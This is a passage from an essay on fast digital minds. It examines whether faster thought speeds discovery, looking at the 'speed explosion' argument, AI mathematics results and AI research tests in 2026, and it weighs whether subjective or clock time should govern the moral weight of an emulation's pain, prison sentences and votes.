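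The story is more convincing about how much the humans could plan than about how soon they could act, because the vials come by post. If delivery alone took one alien day, the humans would wait 167 million years for it, and planning could not speed it up. A fast mind in the humans' position could probably design something dangerous in the first hour and then spend most of the remaining time waiting for laboratories.

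The humans in the story have several advantages besides speed. They have far more geniuses than we do, and at first almost the whole planet works on the problem. Later, most people wait in frozen storage while nine geniuses at a time keep watch. So readers can't tell how much nine ordinary people would have learned in the same half a billion years.

As titotal accepts, a real fast mind would know more than the observer of the apple. An emulation of a physicist would already know general relativity and could spend subjective centuries searching published data for things others had missed.

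### The speed explosion

If fast minds design computers, they might use their thinking time to make themselves faster still. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and traces it to Solomonoff and Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's version, human-level AIs take two years to double their speed, then one year, then six months. If every doubling takes T years of subjective work, the total clock time is

T + T/2 + T/4 + T/8 + … = 2T.

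If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the designers would finish infinitely many doublings within four years. Chalmers adds that if each machine is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence grow without limit within the same four years. After ten generations, the machines would be about 1,000 times faster and, on that scale, 2.6 times more intelligent.

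Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the series before it became infinite, but thinks it could still take speed and intelligence far beyond the human level. On the earlier assumptions, the breaking of chemical bonds limits k to around 5 billion, and a mind starting at human speed would reach that limit after only about 32 doublings.

The argument breaks down sooner if the computers have to be manufactured. Suppose that making each new generation takes a further F years by the clock, however fast its designers think. The first n generations then take

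2T(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + nF

years. The first part still levels off at 2T, but the second keeps growing, so the infinite date disappears. With T = 2 and F = 0.25, or three months in a chip factory, the twenty doublings needed for a millionfold speed-up take about nine years. From then on, speed doubles every three months. That is much slower than an explosion to infinity but would still be astonishingly fast.

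If each generation also needs a new kind of factory that takes two years to build, a millionfold speed-up takes 44 years instead. Testing has the same effect when it takes a fixed time, as when engineers must run a chip for months to see whether it wears out. Hanson's factories, similarly, can copy themselves only so fast. To restore the infinite series, building and testing times would also have to shrink at a steady rate, and faster thought alone doesn't guarantee that.

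The argument also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one takes r times as much as the last, the nth design takes T(r/2)ⁿ⁻¹ clock years. For r = 1.5 and no manufacturing delay, the total is eight years instead of four. For r = 2, every doubling takes two years, so growth is steady rather than explosive. If r is greater than 2, progress slows even though the designers keep getting faster. The graphene researcher's experience suggests that r can be well above 1, at least in some fields.

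### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics should show more clearly than most fields what thinking time can do, because it requires little building or measuring. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years and asks whether the smooth motion of a fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth motion can break down. An internal AI system wrote the proof, and it was checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

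The system's agents, copies of a model that work on their own, found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. There were 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they worked for a total of about 100 years. Because the agents worked in parallel, it doesn't follow that one agent running 10,000 times faster would have done as well, or that one agent at ordinary speed would have succeeded in a century.

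*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked on the same question for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI, and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Comparing 88 hours with a year is therefore not a fair measure of speed, because knowing that a solution exists helps a great deal.

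A month later OpenAI released manuscripts on many more problems, 372 in all, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and the other two relied on that argument. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

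According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's subscription service for difficult questions. A mathematician might easily spend months on a problem of this kind. But the ratio of months to hours doesn't measure how much faster the model thinks, because the model also knows far more of the mathematical literature than any one person does.

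Checking the results is now the slow part. A mathematician who spent a week reading each of the 722 manuscripts would need about 14 years. Computer-checked proofs save much of that time, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code. Somebody still has to check that the code states the right theorem. In around 38 of 290 cases, it states only related or intermediate results, not the paper's main theorem.

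Xena, a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem. A two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks correct, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. An expert spots this at once, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions, which people need time to read. By Amdahl's law, even mathematics stops getting faster once people have to understand each result before anyone builds on it.

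### AI research in 2026

AI research involves more waiting, because a new training method has to be tried on real computers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI models' best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain, even though they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments.

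Thinking faster would not have shortened those experiments. If a graphics card costs $3 an hour to rent, $3,000 pays for 1,000 hours, or about five days on eight cards. A model that thought a million times faster would still have waited five days for the results, though it might have chosen better experiments.

The test covers only one method, and newer models may do better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Their November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

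Neither the success in mathematics nor the failure in AI research isolates the effect of speed. OpenAI's model differs from a human mathematician in knowledge and way of reasoning as well as speed, and many copies can work at once. The models in Epoch AI's test may have failed because they lacked a good idea, misread their experiments or ran too few of them. Only the last would be a shortage of time, specifically computer time rather than thinking time.

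A cleaner comparison would use the same model and vary only how long it may think. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a suitable setting, in which a committee would choose a historical breakthrough and the AI would receive everything known before it but nothing from afterwards. Researchers could then give the same system a day, ten days or a hundred days to make the discovery.

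To study discoveries that need experiments, researchers could use virtual worlds like those in ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026). ARIA, a British research funding agency, put an AI system called Albert into five simulated worlds with laws unlike the Earth's, which it had to find by trial and error. Newer models did much better than those of six months earlier, though unevenly across subjects. More elaborate software around the model brought almost no automatic benefit. Because the gains came from changing the model, they don't show what more time would do for the same one. If a system did no better with a hundred days of thought than with ten, running it ten times faster would only produce the same results sooner.

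## Whether a fast mind's time counts for more: the four-year prison sentence

Suppose a court sentences an emulation that runs 1,000 times faster than a human to four years in prison. Four years by the clock would be 4,000 subjective years for the prisoner, while four subjective years would pass in about 35 hours. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) uses an emulation's four-year sentence to show that a mind's speed raises moral questions people have never had to answer.

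A related question is whether it is more urgent to relieve a fast AI's pain than a human's. Suppose a helper can treat either patient in five minutes while the other waits. The human would suffer for five more minutes, but an AI thinking 1,000 times as fast as a human would suffer for three and a half subjective days. If subjective time is what counts, the helper should treat the AI first, even if its pain is much milder. It would be better still to pause the AI while treating the human, because the AI would experience no time during the pause.

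Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which says that when the duration of an experience matters morally for its own sake, subjective duration is what counts. They don't argue for it. They think a stimulant drug that makes an hour seem longer probably adds little subjective time, because it doesn't speed up the brain's basic computations much. More likely, the brain switches between thoughts more often and spends less subjective time on each.

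Ordinary rules against discrimination don't settle the matter. A rule that silicon minds count as much as biological ones requires the court to treat the emulation like a human in the same situation, but no human has ever experienced 4,000 years during a four-year sentence.

### The case for subjective time

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the same principle to the value of a longer life. They think that if a digital mind lives thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, we should measure its gain in subjective time.

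This would let digital minds buy more life in a way that rich people can't. A digital mind's running cost rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so by spending twice as much it can get about twice as much life out of a clock year. Shulman and Bostrom expect each extra year of life to cost more only as speeds approach the limits of technology.

The money that runs one mind at k = 1,000 could instead run 1,000 minds at human speed. The two options differ in who benefits. Some philosophers think we should improve the lives of those who already exist, and that creating extra happy people doesn't benefit anyone. On their view, giving an existing mind 1,000 more years would count for a great deal, but creating 1,000 new minds might count for nothing.

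Digital minds might also need fewer resources per year of life. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. This is a politer name for Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that maximizing total happiness would mean sacrificing everyone to it.

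A super-beneficiary need not have a higher moral status than a human. A subjective hour of toothache could count equally for both, and the fast mind would fit more of those hours into a day. Giving it a higher moral status as well would count its speed twice.

The main reason to measure by subjective time is the intuition that a life is equally good at any speed. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), a short blog post, bases this on the principle that two experiences have the same value in themselves if they are exactly alike to live through. An emulation's subjective hour of toothache lasts an hour by the clock at human speed and 3.6 seconds at k = 1,000. The emulation has the same sensations and thoughts in the same order both times, so by this principle the two toothaches are equally bad.

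Measuring pleasure by clock time has odd consequences. An emulation running at a thousandth of human speed experiences only 3.6 subjective seconds of a concert in a clock hour. By this measure, those seconds are worth as much as a full hour at human speed, but take about a thousandth of the computing. Slowing down happy emulations would then increase the amount of happiness in the world.

### Judged and felt duration

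In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that subjective time matters this much. He argues that if two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock, one isn't worse merely because it feels longer.

He first distinguishes how long people judge a pain to be from how long it feels. Someone who was in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. So if subjective duration matters, the experience itself must differ.

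The difference between judged and felt duration is hard to study, because people who say that time flew may only mean that it was later than they expected when they looked at a clock. Still, the two do seem to be distinct. In experiments with sounds lasting up to half a minute, people's reports of how fast time was passing were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sounds lasted.

A fast emulation's normal pace would seem as ordinary to it as ours does to us. Mogensen therefore looks for what changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and asks whether fast minds might always have more of it. He considers two theories of what changes and finds both plausible.

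### The speed of thought

On one theory, people sense how quickly events unfold compared with their own thoughts, so the world seems to slow down when their thinking speeds up. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips use this theory to explain what people report after accidents. In one study, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Most people interviewed in the study said their thoughts had sped up.

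Mogensen argues that if this theory is right, felt duration has no importance of its own. If two people have equally intense toothache for one minute, and one has more thoughts during that minute, the extra thoughts don't in themselves make that person's pain worse. Thoughts of dread about what comes next might make it worse, but only by making it more intense.

This seems right about the two toothache patients, who have the same pain and differ only in their other thoughts. But running an emulation faster speeds up the pain too. At k = 1,000, a clock minute contains nearly 17 subjective hours of toothache, with a thousand times as many throbs and failed attempts to ignore them. Someone could agree with Mogensen that the feeling of time dragging doesn't matter in itself and still think this extra mental life matters.

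His worry about units is more serious. Nobody knows of a natural unit for amounts of thought, so comparing very different minds may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. It is hard to say, for example, how much more a bee lives through in a minute than a human does. Two runs of the same emulation can still be compared, because every event in one has a counterpart in the other.

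### Moments of experience

The other theory goes back to von Baer, the naturalist who imagined people living a whole life in under a month. He thought experience is a series of separate moments, like the frames of a film, and that we measure time by how quickly they follow one another. In a recent version by the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme, each moment feels like one unit of time, so an event feels longer if it spans more moments.

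There is some evidence that experience comes in frames. A wheel can seem to turn backwards on film because the camera takes separate pictures, and people sometimes see the same illusion with their own eyes in steady light. In one experiment, people watched a stream of vertical lines, some of which had a small sideways break. Two breaks in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. When breaks came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, the first two cancelled but the third did not, even though it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. This suggests that the brain had finished one frame and begun another.

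Mogensen then asks why dividing a minute of pain into more frames should make it worse. He rejects the answer that pain is made up of frames, because a mind could have continuous experience with no separate frames. If each unbroken stretch of such a mind's experience counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second.

More frames might let a mind feel brief peaks of pain that a slower mind would average out. That would make the pain worse overall if badness rises faster than intensity. For example, suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain spends equal time at intensities 2 and 8. Its badness is 25 for a mind that feels only the average intensity of 5, but averages (4 + 64)/2 = 34 for a mind that feels both levels. Nobody knows whether slower minds average pain in this way, though, and a steady pain would be no worse with more frames.

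Mogensen also considers the possibility that people are briefly unconscious between frames without noticing. Let each conscious moment last x milliseconds and each gap last y milliseconds. A person in pain then feels it for only x/(x + y) of the time. If the moments keep their length but come more often, the gaps shrink, and the person feels pain for more of each minute. At most, the gaps disappear and the person feels it all the time. The pain can therefore get worse by a factor of no more than

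(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x.

| Gap length divided by moment length (y/x) | Share of waking time a person is conscious | Greatest possible increase in pain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 9 | 10% | 10 times |
| 999,999 | 0.0001% | 1 million times |

If moments of consciousness and the gaps between them are equally long, the pain can at most double. For it to become a million times worse, people would have to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives, or less than a tenth of a second a day.

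An emulation wouldn't get even this limited increase. Running its program k times faster shortens its conscious moments and the gaps between them equally, so it is conscious for the same share of the time as before. Mogensen also points out that the explanation measures pain by clock time, because extra moments make things worse only by filling more of that time.

The calculation rules out gaps as a reason to think that a fast mind's pain is a million times worse. But it doesn't affect the view that what matters is how much of the process of being in pain takes place, however long each part lasts. Someone who holds this view can accept that minds may be continuous and still say that a mind going through the same changes twice as fast has twice as much pain per clock minute.

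### One life at several speeds

Mogensen addresses that view with the story of Simone. Tiny probes record everything her nervous system does from birth to death. Engineers later use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer several times. Some runs take decades and others less than an hour. In the story, each run is conscious and has exactly Simone's experiences.

Many people feel sure that all these lives are equally good as far as the experiences go. If they're right, clock time can't be what matters. Mogensen examines two arguments for their view.

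One argument is that Simone's copies couldn't tell the difference. He replies that to compare two lives, we must first decide which moments to pair up. If a fast run packs 80 years into an hour, then after half an hour the fast Simone is 40 and the original is a newborn baby. Those moments are easy to tell apart. The moments match if we pair those at which both are 40, but this assumes that we should pair them by subjective time, which is the point in dispute.

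Mogensen has a counterexample to the idea that two experiences count equally if there is some way of pairing up their moments so that nobody could tell the paired moments apart. In one case, a simple mind with almost no memory feels a perfectly steady pain for one second and then ceases to exist. In the other, the same mind feels the same pain for two seconds. If we pair each time t in the short pain with 2t in the long one, every pair matches exactly, yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

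The counterexample shows that two experiences can match moment for moment and still differ in value, but it doesn't show that clock time explains the difference. The mind runs at the same speed in both cases, so the two-second pain also lasts twice as long in subjective time, and supporters of subjective time can agree that it is worse. The counterexample therefore doesn't challenge their main intuition about Simone's case, where every run contains the same amount of mental life and only the clock time differs.

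The other argument is that every run performs the same computation. Computer scientists usually define a computation as a sequence of steps, without specifying how long each one takes. If the mind is a computation, its speed should make no difference to its experiences. Mogensen replies that leaving time out of the model doesn't show that time is irrelevant to minds. Real thoughts take time, so a theory that omits it is incomplete. Similarly, describing a journey as a list of towns wouldn't show that the journey took no time.

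This reply is right that a description that omits time can't prove that time is unimportant, but such a description can't show that time is important either. The complete theory might include the timing of experiences without making slower ones count for more.

### Two brains and an arcade game

The argument from identical computation also applies to brains. Suppose two identical brains go through the same physical events, but in one of them signals travel twice as fast and neurons fire at half the intervals. The faster brain would have the same toothache in half the time. It seems strange to call that toothache only half as bad when everything that happened in the slower brain also happened in the faster one.

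The example of the two brains makes the intuition more vivid and removes the need for a theory of computation. It doesn't prove the intuition, because someone who measures pain by the clock can reply that each event in the slower brain lasts longer, which is a real physical difference. I find the intuition more convincing than that reply, mainly because measuring by the clock makes it so easy to create happiness by slowing a happy mind down.

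This applies only to experiences. Many philosophers think well-being also includes getting what one wants. If two mothers want their children to grow up healthy, and the children do, the mother who thinks twice as fast doesn't obviously benefit twice as much.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a fuller defence of subjective time. In its thought experiment, a person wakes up in an arcade and learns that their whole life so far was a game that lasted a few minutes. In one version, the machine sped up their brain and they really lived through those decades. In another, they played for a few minutes at normal speed, and the machine gave them false memories of a long life. Most of us would feel that the first version contained far more of a life, even though both took the same time by the clock.

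The essay also has an objection to counting frames. Suppose that doubling the frame rate doubled the pace of experience but left the rest of the mind at its usual speed. Five minutes into a ten-minute conversation, a person would already have experienced the end of it. This is absurd, so extra frames alone could only make experience more finely detailed. The objection is convincing, so the speed of thought is the better account of subjective time.

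The paper then distinguishes two ways to think about well-being. On the "container view", well-being is an amount of something valuable that people happen to contain. On the "subject view", it matters only because it is good or bad *for* someone. Let E(t) be how good an experience is at clock time t, and T(t) the amount of subjective time the person has lived by then. On the container view, it is natural to add up well-being over clock time, as ∫E(t)dt. On the subject view, it is natural to add it up over the person's mental life, as ∫E(t)T′(t)dt. For a mind running at a constant k times normal speed, T′(t) is k, so the second total is k times the first. With time measured in seconds, a clock minute at an intensity of 5 comes to 300 units on the first measure and 300,000 on the second if k = 1,000.

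The formula makes the disagreement precise but doesn't resolve it. It depends on the premise that a person is the stream of thought that speeds up. According to the author, Mogensen responded that we might equally be our feelings, in which case the speed of thought has no obvious role. The author takes this seriously and admits being more certain of the intuition than of any principle behind it.

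Suppose a brain processes 1,000 molecules of a hormone in one second, and then, running at half speed, processes another 1,000 in two seconds. The amount processed is the same both times. But if we took snapshots at regular intervals and added up the molecules in each, the total would be twice as large at half speed. Measuring pain by clock time is like adding up the snapshots. Pain might not work like a hormone, but the comparison shows that clock time isn't automatically the neutral way to measure an experience.

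### Evidence from animals

Fast digital minds are hypothetical, but some animals may already experience more in a minute than we do. Jason Schukraft, in a 2020 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that species differ in subjective time in morally relevant ways. He used 13 measures of nerves, reactions and senses to estimate that the slowest and fastest species differ by no more than a factor of 100, with humans somewhere in the middle. He thought songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments in a minute as people.

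One measure is how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady. Mogensen gives the figures for several animals.

| Animal | Flicker rate at which light looks steady | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Human | About 60 times a second | 1 |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 times a second | 2.4 |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200 to 350 times a second | 3.3 to 5.8 |

Animals with fast vision can also act quickly. The assassin fly needs 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare to act on it, while human light receptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling to the brain.

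These figures are good evidence that a fly sees finer divisions of time than we do, but weaker evidence that it experiences more time. A camera that takes more pictures per second doesn't record a longer event. In people, too, how long an event seems can differ from how finely they see it. People in danger often report that time slows down, but when researchers tested volunteers' vision during a frightening free fall, they found no sign that the volunteers could see finer divisions of time. Flicker rates alone therefore can't show that a minute of a bee's pain counts for as much as several minutes of ours.

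Schukraft also argues that duration should work like intensity. If the same electric shock hurts one animal more than another, how much it hurts matters, not the strength of the current. By analogy, how long the pain is for the animal should matter, rather than how long it lasts by the clock. But the strength of the current corresponds to how long the shock lasts, and how much it hurts corresponds to how long the pain lasts. The analogy therefore shows that we should time the pain instead of the shock, and we could still do that with a clock.

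An emulation is a clearer case than a bee. At k = 1,000 it could see a light flicker 60,000 times a second, but it would also think, feel and remember 1,000 times faster than a human. Its engineers would have set its speed, so we wouldn't have to infer it from its eyesight.

### Paused and slowed computation

All of this assumes that an emulation would be conscious at any speed. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) surveys objections to digital consciousness. One is that physical time may matter in ways that the usual definition of computation leaves out. The paper quotes earlier questions from the philosopher Derek Shiller, a co-author. If someone pauses a computation mid-experience for 1,000 years, does the experience stretch over the whole pause, or does the subject feel nothing? What would a computer experience if it took one step every thousand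 years?

The natural answer to the first question is that nobody feels anything during the pause, because nothing happens. This is a problem for measuring pain by elapsed time, because ordinary computers pause all the time. In each cycle, a processor's transistors switch and then wait for the next tick. Engineers can slow the processor by lengthening the wait, without slowing the switching.

For example, if each step of an emulation covers a tenth of a millisecond, a subjective minute of pain takes 600,000 steps. A computer that finishes each step in 100 nanoseconds runs them all in 0.06 seconds, so k is 1,000. If the same computer starts a new step only every tenth of a millisecond, the run takes a full minute of clock time, but the computer still spends only 0.06 seconds computing. If the waits between steps contain no pain, both runs contain the same amount of pain, even if pain is measured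 by clock time.

Mogensen mentions the possibility that experience in human brains continues through the waits, as a picture stays on a screen until the next one replaces it. If the same were true of a machine, a 1,000-year pause in the middle of a toothache would mean 1,000 years of pain while nothing was happening in the machine. Supporters of clock time could instead say that slower transistors add pain but waiting doesn't. That is consistent, but it's hard to see why the cause of the delay should matter so much.

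Campero and colleagues cite the philosophers J. B. Ritchie and Colin Klein, who argue that for some tasks, correct timing is part of the computation itself. An airbag controller that reaches the right decision a second late has failed. If consciousness is like this, a computer would have to perform the right steps at the right times to be conscious.

The effect of speeding up an emulation depends on whether consciousness requires events to happen in a certain order or to last a certain time. If one signal must reach a neuron before another, running the whole emulation faster changes nothing, because every interval shrinks by the same factor. But if events must last a particular number of milliseconds, a fast emulation might have different experiences from the original person, or none, and multiplying its pain by k would be useless. Campero and colleagues think the importance of timing calls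 for a richer idea of computation, and don't treat it as a reason to rule out conscious computers. No experiment has yet shown whether consciousness depends on timing in milliseconds.

### Choosing a sentence

The convicted emulation's punishment depends on what the court wants to achieve. If the aim is a loss proportional to the crime, subjective time is the better measure. A sentence of 4,000 subjective years would be far harsher than any human has served, and if Hanson is right about how minds age, the prisoner would lose all mental flexibility within the first few calendar months.

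If a prison sentence is meant to protect the public, the right measure of its length depends on who is in danger. At k = 1,000, 35 hours in prison would protect other emulations running at that speed for four years of their lives, but humans would be at risk again in less than two days. At k = 1 million, a sentence of four subjective years would last just over two minutes. The Principle of Subjective Rate of Time doesn't settle which measure to use, because it covers only cases where the duration of an experience matters for its own sake, and public safety depends on how long the offender stays away.

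The court could avoid the choice by running the prisoner at human speed. Four clock years would then be four subjective years, and the prison's computing bill would fall by a factor of about 1,000. But the prisoner's friends would live through 4,000 subjective years, so the sentence would also be a kind of exile. Pausing the prisoner for four years would protect the public equally well and cause no suffering during the sentence, but the prisoner would miss just as much of life outside.

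### Votes weighted by speed

Similar problems arise in politics. A law that lasts one clock year binds an emulation at k = 1,000 for 1,000 subjective years, so the emulation seems to have much more at stake than a human voter. That might be a reason to weight votes by speed.

In a city of one million humans and 2,000 emulations at k = 1,000, the emulations would have 0.2 per cent of the votes if everyone had one vote each. If votes were weighted by speed, the emulations would have two million votes to the humans' one million and would win every election in which they agreed. Any of them could also double their vote by paying for twice as much computing to run twice as fast.

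Giving each mind one vote would also let people buy votes if emulations can copy themselves. The money that runs one mind at 1,000 times human speed could instead run 1,000 copies at human speed, each with its own vote. A fair system would therefore have to limit both the weight it gives to speed and the votes people can gain by making copies.

Democracies also don't give out votes based only on how much each person stands to gain or lose. The young get no extra votes, although they will usually live under a new law for longer than the old. Someone can believe a fast mind's pain counts for more per clock hour and still want every citizen to have one vote.

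Fast minds could at least settle their own affairs at their own pace. If emulations at k = 1,000 held elections every four subjective years, they would vote about every 35 hours of clock time. Decisions that affect both fast and slow minds, such as how to share the electricity, would be harder.

### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Their median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible and a 50 per cent chance that somebody will have created one by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the subject seriously.

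The experts estimated what share of all digital welfare would belong, ten years after the first digital mind, to digital minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was zero, the median was 7.5 per cent and the mean was 23.1 per cent. If subjective time is the right measure, an emulation with human feelings would pass the 1,000-fold threshold, per clock year, once k exceeded 1,000.

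Some sceptics thought ten years was too short for the necessary breakthroughs, or that companies would have little reason to build such minds when many simpler ones would be cheaper and more useful. Others doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, or that "1,000 times a human's welfare" means anything. Only the doubts about welfare bear on whether a fast mind's time should count for more. The question was also premised on the first digital mind being a machine-learning system, not an emulation, and nobody has a good way to measure the speed-up factor of such a system.

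However, some experts mentioned that faster hardware could give a digital mind ordinary pleasures at a much higher rate. Some also expected an all-or-nothing result, which may help explain why the answers varied so widely. If one digital mind in a hundred had 1,000 times a human's capacity and the rest had human capacity, that one per cent would account for about 91 per cent of the total.
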